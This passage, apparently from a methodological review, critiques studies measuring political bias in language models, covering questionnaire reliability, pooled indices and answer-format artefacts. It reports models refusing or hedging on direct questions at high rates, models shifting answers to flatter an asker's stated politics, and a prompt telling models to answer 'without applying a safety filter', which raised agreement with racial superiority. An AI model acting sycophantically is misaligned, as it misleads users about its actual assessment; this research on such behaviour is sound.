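Most of the fall in t comes from counting models instead of runs, and the rest comes from restoring the four missing models and correcting the two labels. With all 26 models, the difference is still 1.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 2.5. This is moderate evidence that closed models score as more progressive, but it is much weaker than the published p-value implies.

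Treating the 13 models in each group as independent may still overstate the evidence, because seven of the 13 closed models come from OpenAI, and models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. The last row of the table accounts for this by giving each developer one average per group. The gap shrinks only slightly, to 1.16 points, but with so few developers it could be due to chance. This is a severe test because it gives MiniMax's single model the same weight as OpenAI's seven, and the result does not show that the gap is zero.

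Even if the gap between closed and open models is real, its cause is uncertain. Sakhawat and colleagues associate it with the heavier safety training of closed models, but concede that they cannot separate this from other causes without access to the companies' data. Two developers, OpenAI and Google, have models in both groups, which allows a rough check. OpenAI's seven closed models average 4.42, almost the same as the 4.38 its open model scores. Google's two closed Gemini models average 5.41 and its open Gemma model scores 2.13, a large difference in the expected direction. Closed models from the same company can also vary greatly. GPT-4.1 scores 4.78, while its smallest version, GPT-4.1 Nano, scores 1.72, lower than every open model except one. Since several of the open models are small, size may explain part of the apparent effect of closed development.

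Elsewhere in the revised version, Sakhawat and colleagues do use the right unit, the model. Their test of whether questionnaire scores predict labelling errors has 26 observations, one per model.

### Linking two measurements or pooling four

That last test makes the study a linked design. Each model gets one number from the questionnaires and one from the news task, and the researchers keep the two separate so they can test whether they are related. An auditor can instead merge several measurements into a single score. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) does this for 20 conversational models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published it. Rozado has publicly posted the prompts, the models' responses and the annotations.

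Rozado measured each model in four ways. The first compares its vocabulary with that of the US Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats favour, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "tax increases". For the second, the model gives policy recommendations on 27 topics, and another model, GPT-4o mini, classifies each one as left, centrist or right. For the third, the model comments on 290 public figures, and GPT-4o mini classifies the tone as positive or negative. For the fourth, the model takes three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass, ten times each.

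The four results are on different scales, so Rozado standardises each method's scores by subtracting the average over the models and dividing by the standard deviation. A model's index is the unweighted average of its four standardised scores. On this index, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased of the 20 models and Gemini 1.5 Flash the most biased, while GPT-4o ranked 17th.

One good reason to pool the methods is that averaging cancels some of their errors if those errors are independent. Three of the four methods also examine free text, which is closer to what users see than a forced choice between four codes. Rozado checked the vocabulary method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of those outlets.

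The errors of the four methods are not fully independent. The vocabulary method and the policy method analyse some of the same texts, and GPT-4o mini is the judge in two of the four methods. If it tends to rate moderate proposals as left-wing, averaging will not remove that error. Standardising also replaces each method's own zero with the average of the models tested, so an index of zero means that a model is typical of this group, and a model's index can change when someone adds other models to the comparison. The evidence that most of these models lean left comes from the four separate results, which Rozado also reports, and not from the index.

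Pooling also hides disagreement between the measurements, which a linked design is meant to find. For example, an auditor using the data from the 26-model audit could miss such disagreement by standardising the economic score on the Compass and the average labelling error across all 26 models, then averaging the two.

| | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compass economic score | −5.93 | −3.65 |
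| Average labelling error | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| Compass score, standardised | −1.58 | +0.03 |
| Labelling error, standardised | +0.52 | −0.97 |
| Pooled index | −0.53 | −0.47 |

The two models have almost the same index for opposite reasons. GPT-5 Mini gives some of the most left-wing answers on economics, but its news labels lean left less than average. Llama 3 8B is typical on the questionnaire but has the second-largest leftward error on the news. The index does not show this difference, which matters to someone choosing a model to label articles.

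In Rozado's study, the questionnaires place base models, which have not yet had post-training, near the political centre, while the other three methods find a mild lean to the left. Rozado suspects that base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, which would pull their scores towards the middle. If so, a quarter of the index for these models comes from a result that is mostly noise.

GPT-4o's rank is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is the fourth most biased of 20 models in Rozado's ranking, but in the 26-model audit, 18 of the other 25 models sit further left on the economic axis of the Compass. The two findings may be compatible, because the studies compare GPT-4o with different models and three of Rozado's methods do not use questionnaires. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

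## Whether a questionnaire score survives a change of wording, format or language

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes details that should not matter. A reliable measurement can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much. A model's answers to a political questionnaire can vary by chance from run to run. They can also depend on the wording around each statement, the order and labels of the options, whether the model picks an option or writes freely, and the language of the test. (Clues about who is asking can also affect the answers, but they raise separate questions.) A score can hold steady when one of these details changes and shift when another does, so calling it "stable" means little unless the auditor states what changed.

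### Experiments from 2024

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews 12 studies that gave the Political Compass to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force the model to choose one of the four answers, and only three tested robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompt. The paper also reports its own experiments on ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all run at a temperature of zero.

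Röttger and colleagues first listed the four options without requiring a choice, and most models did not choose. Three of the four GPT versions never gave a valid answer. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one for only 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included a statement that the model cannot express opinions and 63 argued both sides, while only 6 were outright refusals. The researchers argue that if a model has to be pushed into picking a side, the side it picks is weak evidence about the model. This is a good objection to claims about how a model ordinarily talks, but it has less force where the model must choose anyway, as when software requires a label.

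The effect of pressure also varied by model. The Llama 2 models mostly picked an option when plainly told to, but stopped complying when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". The GPT-4 versions hardly ever picked an option, whatever threat the prompt contained.

The researchers then tried ten versions of the opening question on the two models that complied most, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much two of these versions could change each model's results.

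| Model | Opening question | Economic axis | Social axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | asks it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each pair of results is about three points apart, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass website's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Still, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten openings, so the quadrant was much more reliable than the position within it.

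Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece that takes a clear stance. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels matched those of human annotators on all but one of 200 samples. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it chose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. The researchers recommend "local" claims, which describe a model's answers in one specified setting, over general claims about its values.

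### Volatility and eta-squared

Sakhawat and colleagues designed their 26-model audit partly in response to these results. For the ten repeated runs they report volatility, which they define as the average distance between a model's individual results and its average position. On the Compass, whose axes are 20 points long, volatility ranges from 0.07 points for Claude 4 Sonnet to 1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can compare these figures between models but not between inventories, because the published numbers for the Compass and SapplyValues are the square root of the summed squares of the standard deviations on each axis, while those for 8Values are a plain average of the four standard deviations.

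Their main evidence of reliability is eta-squared (η²), the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between models:

η² = variation between models ÷ total variation

Variation here means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Suppose model A scores −5 and −4 under two wordings, and model B scores −2 and −1. The overall average is −3, so the variation is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. Replacing each score with its model's own average (−4.5 or −1.5) gives 4 × 2.25 = 9. Eta-squared is therefore 9/10 = 0.90, although the change of wording raised both models' scores by one point.

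In the audit's repeated runs, eta-squared, the share of variation in scores that the model accounts for, is between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on the axis. To test wording, the researchers gave seven models the same ten opening phrases that Röttger and colleagues had used. On the five axes in the main table, the model accounts for 90% to 98% of the variation and the wording for less than 2%. The abstract reports this as an eta-squared above 0.90, but that does not hold for the authority axis of SapplyValues, which the main table omits. According to the full results in the appendix, the model accounts for only 73% of the variation on that axis.

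A high eta-squared shows that scores vary more between models than within each model. It does not show that any one model's score is precise, because eta-squared depends on which models are in the study. Readers can use the audit's published averages and standard deviations to recalculate it with some models left out.

| Scores | Models included | η² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compass, economic axis, ten wordings | all seven | 0.99 |
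| | without Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.97 |
| | only Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B | 0.16 |
| SapplyValues, authority axis, ten repeated runs | all 26 | 0.88 |
| | without Grok 4 | 0.71 |

No model's answers became less stable from one row to the next. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B are each quite steady, but their averages are only 0.14 points apart, so wording and chance account for most of the small variation between their answers. On the authority axis, a single unusual model raises the figure from 0.71 to 0.88. Likewise, the low figure of 0.73 may mean that the seven models hold similar positions on authority rather than that their answers are especially erratic.

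The small share for wording also captures only effects that the models have in common. If a phrase moves half the models to the left and the other half equally far to the right, its average effect is zero. There is a hint of this in the 2024 results, where asking how a model "perceives" a proposition gave Mistral the more left-wing of its two results in the table above and GPT-3.5 the less left-wing of its two. The audit counts such opposite reactions in the remainder and can't separate them from chance, because each model answered only once under each wording.

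The spread in points is more informative. Across the ten wordings, the standard deviation on the economic axis runs from 0.12 for GPT-4o Mini to 0.40 for DeepSeek v3.2, which implies a gap of roughly 1.2 points between DeepSeek's highest and lowest scores. That is much smaller than the shifts in 2024, probably in large part because the models are newer and bigger. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron et al., 2024) found that political answers became more reliable as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

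The test was also easier, however, because the opening phrase was part of a long template that had already introduced a standardised survey, listed the options and fixed the format of the reply. Sakhawat and colleagues did not reword the statements because a reworded item in a standard questionnaire needs fresh validation. That is a fair reason, but it does not apply to the order of the options or their labels, which they also kept fixed.

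Their own data suggest that other details matter more than the opening phrase. Between the repeated runs and the follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average moved 1.0 point to the left on the economic axis and 0.7 points in the libertarian direction. Its standard deviation on the economic axis fell from 0.72 across ten repetitions of one wording to 0.23 across ten different wordings, which should have spread the scores at least as widely, since chance affects both. Something besides the opening phrase probably changed, perhaps the rest of the prompt or the version of the model behind the name.

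### Three hundred versions of one test

*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied far more at once. It tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Each test configuration combined one of 14 languages with a choice of introductory text, instruction wording, layout, answer keys (such as letters or numbers) and option order. These choices allow 13,440 combinations when the model is not assigned a role. The researchers drew 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a sample evenly over the settings of every factor, so each language came up about 21 times. They repeated the tests at three levels of numerical precision because people often run open models in compressed form.

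In this part of the study, the researchers used the probability that a model assigned to each of the four answer keys instead of having it write an answer. They averaged the corresponding scores, weighted by these probabilities. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40% therefore counts as partly both, and random sampling of words does not affect the score. This required the Compass's scoring rule, which the team reconstructed by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website.

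The researchers then divided the uncertainty in a model's coordinate into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the coordinate on one axis and s is a configuration. The first term, which the researchers call response entropy, is the uncertainty within a configuration, averaged over all 300. The second, prompt sensitivity, is the variation between configurations. A model has only response entropy if its answers split evenly between the same two options in every configuration, and only prompt sensitivity if it always gives the same answer within a configuration but different answers across configurations. The researchers split prompt sensitivity further into a part for each factor and a remainder that no single factor explains.

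This division shows why results at a low temperature can be misleading. As the researchers lowered the temperature, response entropy fell but prompt sensitivity rose, and for the larger models the total stayed roughly flat. At a temperature of zero, a model that slightly prefers one answer gives it every time the same prompt is repeated, so it looks perfectly reliable, but a small change in the prompt can change its answer. This may explain some of the large swings in the 2024 experiments, which used a temperature of zero, whereas the 26-model audit used 0.7.

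With thousands of configurations per model, almost every factor had a statistically significant effect, so effect size matters more than the p-value. The researchers also ran an English-only version in which the models first wrote an answer and then chose the option that matched it. The table includes results from both versions.

| What changed | Effect on the coordinates |
| --- | --- |
| Language | often 0.5 to 0.8 points |
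| Question before or after the options | smaller than language |
| Numerical precision | smallest, at least in the larger models |
| A reminder that this is a political test | most runs slightly closer to the centre |
| Writing an answer before choosing | about 0.7 points left and 0.7 libertarian, but possibly zero |
| Qwen's reasoning mode instead of ordinary chat | 0.3 points left, with no clear social effect |
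| An instruction to accept each premise, in chat | 0.6 to 3.1 points towards authoritarian |

The comparison between writing and choosing uses only 12 matching prompts per model, so its result is very uncertain. Qwen's reasoning mode also used different temperature settings, so the reasoning may not have caused the shift.

The instruction in the last row told the model to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". It raised average agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). It also raised agreement that astrology is accurate by 1.20, so the effect was partly a general tendency to agree with whatever the statement claimed. An instruction that changes how the model interprets the task can evidently affect its answers much more than replacing "opinion" with a synonym.

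### Whether language changes the politics

A shift of 0.5 to 0.8 points is modest compared with the differences between models in the 26-model audit, where the models' average economic scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Changing the language could therefore reorder models that are close together, but it would seldom move a clearly left-libertarian model into another quadrant. This assumes that the leading commercial models react to a change of language about as strongly as the smaller open models in the multilingual study, which may not be true.

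The researchers interpret the shifts as drift in the measurement. When they assigned political roles, the roles kept roughly the same arrangement in every language while the whole pattern moved a little. If a model had absorbed a separate political culture with each language, the arrangement might have changed between languages. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian, which have less training text, shifted the scores about as much as French and German.

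*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) complicates this reading. It tested eight models on the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes with 30 statements. Answers run from 1 to 6, and a higher average is more authoritarian. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin than in English, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people most need strict discipline rose from 2.67 in English to 4.00 in Mandarin. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 3.86 in Mandarin, above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Adding a neutral option to the scale made no significant difference.

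Eight models from different companies shifted in the same direction, which random drift would not produce. One explanation is that Chinese-language training text is more favourable to authority. Another is that the translated statements are slightly milder or more conventional than the originals, which would affect every model alike. Native speakers reviewed the translations, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Giving both versions to bilingual people would help, because a shift in their answers would point to the wording.

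### Constant answers and false centrists

The order of the options is a particular concern with the Compass. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that ignored the statements and always picked the first option would score about (0, +4.4), in the middle of the economic axis but well into the authoritarian half.

The effect of giving the same answer to every statement depends on how many statements point each way. Agreeing moves the economic score to the right on nine of the 18 economic statements and to the left on the other nine, so a constant answer cancels out. On the 43 social statements, agreeing moves the score one way on 31 and the other way on 12, a surplus of 19. Going from one extreme answer to the other on a social statement moves the score by 0.47 points on average, or about 0.235 points either side of the middle. Giving the same extreme answer throughout therefore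 shifts the social score by 19 × 0.235, or about 4.5 points. Using the exact weights gives 4.4.

The paper gives the first option as "strongly disagree", but that does not seem to match the sign of the social score. Agreeing with most of the social statements, such as those in favour of the death penalty and of spanking children, counts as authoritarian. A model that strongly agreed with everything should therefore land near (0, +4.4), and one that strongly disagreed near (0, −4.4). The paper may have the direction reversed, but the artefact is the same size either way.

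Strongly disagreeing with every statement would produce a large artefact, a social score almost identical to the 26 audited models' average of −4.32. Constant disagreement cannot explain their whole profile, because it would give an economic score of zero and theirs averages −3.69. But a mere readiness to disagree would still make a model look more libertarian. The free-text results from 2024 fit this idea. All the reversals went from agreement to disagreement, and on the social axis 69% of Mistral's changes and 85% of GPT-3.5's were in the libertarian direction. If a model switched to disagreement on social statements at random, about 72% of the changes would be libertarian (31 out of 43).

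To remove the effect of option order, the multilingual study used four arrangements: the original, one with the answer labels reversed, one with the keys reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that always picks the first option strongly disagrees with every statement in half the arrangements and strongly agrees in the other half, so its answers average out to zero. The same happens with a model that always picks the key "A". The method does not cancel a tendency to agree, because a model that always picks "agree", wherever it appears, gives the same answer in all four arrangements.

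With this correction, a model whose answers don't depend on the statements scores as a perfect centrist. The researchers therefore also calculated what share of individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, with 50% expected by chance, and what share were "strongly" agree or disagree.

| Model, with no role assigned | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian | "Strongly" answers, economic axis |
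| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 71% | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 67% | 69% | 67% |

The smallest Gemma model scores near the centre because its answers, though mostly strong, have no consistent direction and cancel out. The largest Gemma model can also score nearer the centre when the prompt asks it to play a centrist, but it mostly takes the same sides as before and expresses them more mildly. Its share of strong economic answers falls from 61% to 21%, while 64% of its answers still point left. The coordinates alone would not reveal this difference between the two models.

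### Generated answers and token probabilities

The 26-model audit contains an unplanned test of answer format. To find out whether post-training causes the models' shared political profile, Sakhawat and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models with their base versions. Base models often fail to return a properly formatted answer, so for both versions the researchers calculated how probable each permitted answer was as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable one. The post-trained versions had also taken the questionnaires in the ordinary way, by generating answers, so their results under the two methods can be compared.

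| Compass position (economic, social) | Base version, by probabilities | Post-trained, by probabilities | Post-trained, by generated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | (−0.6, −4.6) | (−1.0, −1.3) | (−3.7, −3.9) |
| Llama 3 70B | (−0.5, −4.3) | (−4.2, −2.7) | (−3.8, −4.3) |

For the 8B model, changing the method moved the economic score by 2.7 points and the social score by 2.6 points. The economic shift is about seven times the 0.4 points that the comparison attributes to post-training. Chance is unlikely to explain these shifts, because the standard deviations over the ten generated runs were only 0.8 and 0.5. The 70B model's scores moved less, by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Other parts of the prompt may also have differed between the two procedures, so the shifts may not be due to the method alone.

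The base models' scores are also suspect because both lie close to (0, −4.4), where a model would land if it gave the same extreme answer to nearly every proposition. The researchers did not rotate the order of the options, so a base model could have reached this position through a preference for one answer code. If it did, its score is not a valid baseline, and the 70B model's move of 3.75 points to the left may show only that post-training taught it to respond to the statements.

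Even at face value, the comparison gives mixed support to the idea that post-training created the libertarian-left profile. Both models moved left on the economic axis, the smaller one barely, and both became less libertarian on the social axis. On SapplyValues, both became more progressive, by 2.2 and 5.9 points. This is weak evidence about what post-training does, because it comes from two related models with one run each and a questionable baseline. Rotating the options and checking how often the base models changed their answers would make it much stronger.

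### Essays instead of options

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's *PRISM* has a model write a short essay about each proposition instead of asking for its opinion. A second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rates how far the essay agrees with the proposition, or marks it as neutral or as a refusal. These ratings replace the questionnaire answers in calculating the model's position on the Compass. Anyone can check a rating by reading the essay.

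The researchers applied both methods to 21 models. On average, models refused 13% of the direct questions but only 1% of the essays. The paper also reports fewer neutral results for essays than for direct questions, 6% against 9%, but its figures for individual models average about 10%. A model that refuses direct questions can write neutral essays instead. Claude 2.1, for example, refused 83% of the direct questions and only 1% of the essays, but 52% of its essays were neutral.

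Across models, the two methods' economic scores correlated at 0.83 and their social scores at 0.56, so one method's social scores account for only about 31% of the variation in the other's (0.56²). The evidence supports the claim that essays produce usable answers from more models. It does not establish Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's conclusion that essays estimate a model's leanings more accurately. Testing that would require an independent way to know a model's position, which neither method provides.

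Essays also add a new source of error, the rater. In the first study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings matched those of human judges on 88.6% of a sample of essays. That is good enough for averages unless the errors lean in one direction. Rozado's use of a model as judge has the same weakness. The method also requires reducing an argument to a single degree of agreement, as the free-text experiments of 2024 did.

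Azzopardi and Moshfeghi later used essays to place 27 models, and three of the names also appear in the 26-model audit.

| Compass position (economic, social) | By chosen options | By essays | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | (−5.9, −5.8) | (−6.2, −6.3) | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | (−2.8, −4.9) | (−0.4, −3.2) | 2.9 |
| Command R | (−1.4, +0.6) | (−4.3, −5.4) | 6.6 |

Some of these differences may come from different versions of a model under one name. The essay study also lists identical coordinates for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, possibly a copying error, so no single entry is strong evidence. But the scores do not all shift in the same direction, so an auditor cannot simply correct for the shift. GPT-4o scores closer to the centre when it writes essays than when it chooses between options, while Command R scores much further from it. Command R is the most authoritarian of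 the 26 models when it chooses between options, and the fifth most libertarian of the 27 when it writes essays.

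## Whether answers depend on who seems to be asking

People's answers to a survey can depend on who seems to be asking, which survey researchers call an interviewer effect. A 1988 study examined how an interviewer's race affected Black respondents' answers to questions about race. The counterpart in language models is sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. Post-training is a likely cause, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

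Auditors usually treat a questionnaire score as the model's fixed political position, whoever is asking. If the answers depend on the asker, the model's position varies with the kind of asker, and an ordinary audit measures only its position for a tester who reveals no politics.

### The experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It used the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, for which Pew has the answers of Democrats and Republicans. The models first answered every question under a default prompt, which contained no information about the asker.

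The researchers then repeated the Compass, the quiz and the 500 panel questions with the widest partisan gaps, changing only the asker's stated identity. One version opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". Other versions introduced the asker as a university researcher who audits AI, or as a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank. The two stages produced 30,990 responses.

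The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to compare a model's answer with each party's answers. This distance is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. They divided it by the largest possible movement to get a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Democrats split 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% across them, and Republicans 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. A model answers "support", the second option. To match it, 40% of Democrats would have to move one step from the first option, 15% one step from the third, and 5% two steps from the fourth. The total is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65, and dividing by the maximum of three steps gives a distance of 0.22. For Republicans, the total is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.10 and the distance is 0.37, so the model's answer is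 closer to the Democrats' answers.

| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly support | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Support | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Oppose | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Under the default prompt, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions. This range fell to 14–43% when the asker was a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. On the Compass, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the conservative asker moved five of the six models from the left of the midpoint to the right. Repeating the panel questions several times and at a temperature of zero gave much the same results, so chance does not explain them.

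### The argument about the default asker

The experiment leaves little doubt that these models' answers depend on the stated politics of the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel go further and argue that the left lean under the default prompt is itself partly sycophancy towards the auditor. Their argument has four premises:

1. The default prompt implies a particular asker. When the researchers had the models describe the person behind the question, 94% of 353 descriptions named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.
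2. The models expect this asker to want a left-leaning answer.
3. A progressive asker changes little, because the default asker already seems to want nearly the same answers.
4. The models that lean furthest left by default also move furthest right for a conservative, which suggests that they adapt to an audience and have no fixed ideology.

The evidence for the second premise comes from a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions. Each model first named the option that the asker "wants to hear" and then gave its own answer. Under the default prompt, the models named the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time when the asker was progressive and 19% of the time when the asker was conservative.

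This is suggestive, but the models also placed the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the midpoint. It is not obvious why a centrist would want a Democratic answer three times out of four. Perhaps a model with no information about the asker names the answer it would have given anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such reports show how a model interprets the prompt and may not reveal what causes its answers.

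If the default lean were mostly an adaptation to a supposed academic, it should shrink for other askers with no stated politics. The researchers tested this more directly by repeating the same 30 questions with the asker described as an "ordinary American", a student doing homework or a retiree. The table gives distances from the Democrats' answers.

| Model | Default | Ordinary American | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
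| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The ordinary American persona moved the average by 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. Only GPT-5 moved substantially, about a fifth as far as it did for the conservative. The retiree had a similar average effect to the ordinary American, and the student had almost none. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default prompt may be slightly to the left of a nonpartisan asker, or that "ordinary American" and "retiree" may sound mildly conservative. Either way, most of the left lean remains when the asker is not an academic. The argument could still hold if the models predict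 that ordinary Americans want Democratic answers too, but then the lean would have little to do with auditors.

Describing the asker as a university researcher changed each model's share of Democratic-leaning answers by no more than five percentage points. This fits the argument that the models already assume an academic is asking, since the description would then add nothing. It fits equally well with a model that has a default position and keeps to it when the asker gives no political clue.

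### The correlation between lean and shift

The evidence for the fourth premise is a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model leans by default and how much it shifts for a conservative asker. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.03 to 0.98.

The two quantities also overlap, because the shift is a model's position with a conservative asker minus its default position. Suppose three models have default positions of −1, −2 and −3, and all move to +1 with a conservative asker. Their shifts are 2, 3 and 4, which correlate perfectly with how far left they started, even though all three gave the conservative the same answers.

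As a rough check, the distances in the table above give a correlation of 0.83 between default lean and shift on those 30 questions, close to the published figure. Comparing a model's default lean with its final distance from Democrats with a conservative asker avoids the overlap. That correlation is 0.55, and with six models a value at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The data therefore provide little evidence on whether left-leaning models adapt more than others.

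### Why the shift to the right was larger

Törnberg and Schimmel report that answers shifted eight times as far towards the conservative asker as towards the progressive one. A ceiling effect could explain much of this difference. In the worked example, a model that already answers "support" cannot get closer to the Democrats, because "strongly support" would increase the distance from 0.22 to 0.28.

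The shares of questions have a ceiling too. From a baseline of 70% to 77%, the progressive asker could add at most 23 to 30 percentage points and added 10 to 17. The conservative asker could remove at most 70 to 77 points and removed 28 to 62. As fractions of the maximum possible shifts, the two are similar. The ratio of eight is also unstable, because its denominator is a leftward shift of only 0.010. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive asker's average effect on the distance from Democrats was zero.

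Törnberg and Schimmel themselves point out that the ceiling predicts their correlations, whereas a trained resistance to conservative cues would predict that the most left-leaning models move least. This is a reasonable argument against trained resistance. But the asymmetry cannot show where the default lean comes from, because a ceiling would produce it whether the lean came from sycophancy or from a position the model takes regardless of who is asking.

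*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that starts off-centre may move further in one direction but end up closer to its target in the other. An auditor who reports only how far the model moved, or only how close it came to the target, can make it look more responsive to one side than it is.

### An asker or an instruction

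Models may also treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. The shift would then show that they follow instructions, not that they try to please the user.

Törnberg and Schimmel give two replies. First, the models expected a Democratic answer even under the default prompt, which contains no such request. Second, they argue that strongly left-leaning models should resist an instruction to answer as conservatives, yet these models moved furthest. The second reply assumes that a default lean is a commitment. If every model followed the instruction and gave standard conservative answers, those that started furthest left would move furthest. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that following instructions almost certainly plays some part.

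An earlier experiment by Batzner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They told models either that the user was a named German politician ("I am") or that the model was ("You are"), then asked about party policies. ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the party of Friedrich Merz, the conservative leader, rose from 54.7% to 63.4% when the user claimed to be Merz and to 67.8% when the model had to play him. For the Green leader, the user's claim had a larger effect than role-play. The researchers had expected role-play to have a clearly stronger effect, and they concluded that "personalization" describes the result better than sycophancy.

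Giving a model an explicit role can change its answers a lot. Bućan and colleagues gave seven models 12 ideological roles, and the role accounted for about 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis. Differences between models accounted for less than 3%. In the 26-model audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, the model accounted for most of the variation, but that audit kept the role constant and varied the wording. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their roles to cover the political spectrum, which makes a large share for the role partly inevitable.

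The best evidence against a pure instruction effect in the 2026 experiment comes from the think tanks. Answers moved to the right when the asker was presented as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, even though this asker said only that the research concerned policy attitudes and did not request a conservative answer. The shift was smaller than the one for the conservative Republican.

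### Later studies

Later studies have mostly used different models and revealed the asker's politics in other ways, so they test the general idea but don't repeat the experiment exactly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) avoids the ambiguous phrase. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, the user reveals a view through ordinary talk, asks for the system's position and then presses twice for a direct answer.

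On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing. Its answers averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones, shifts of 1.6 and 2.0 points. These shifts were far more even than those of the models in the earlier experiment. GPT-5.5's default was also further from the end of the scale than theirs, as expected if the ceiling explanation is right.

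The other five systems declined to take a position in at least 76% of their answers. Timoneda counts a reply that sets out both sides without endorsing either as a refusal. The refusals also depended on the user, although Gemma 4 refused everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in about 3% of those to everyone else.

Adaptation also depended on the topic. All six systems adjusted their answers about pineapple on pizza to the user's opinion, but all condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics.

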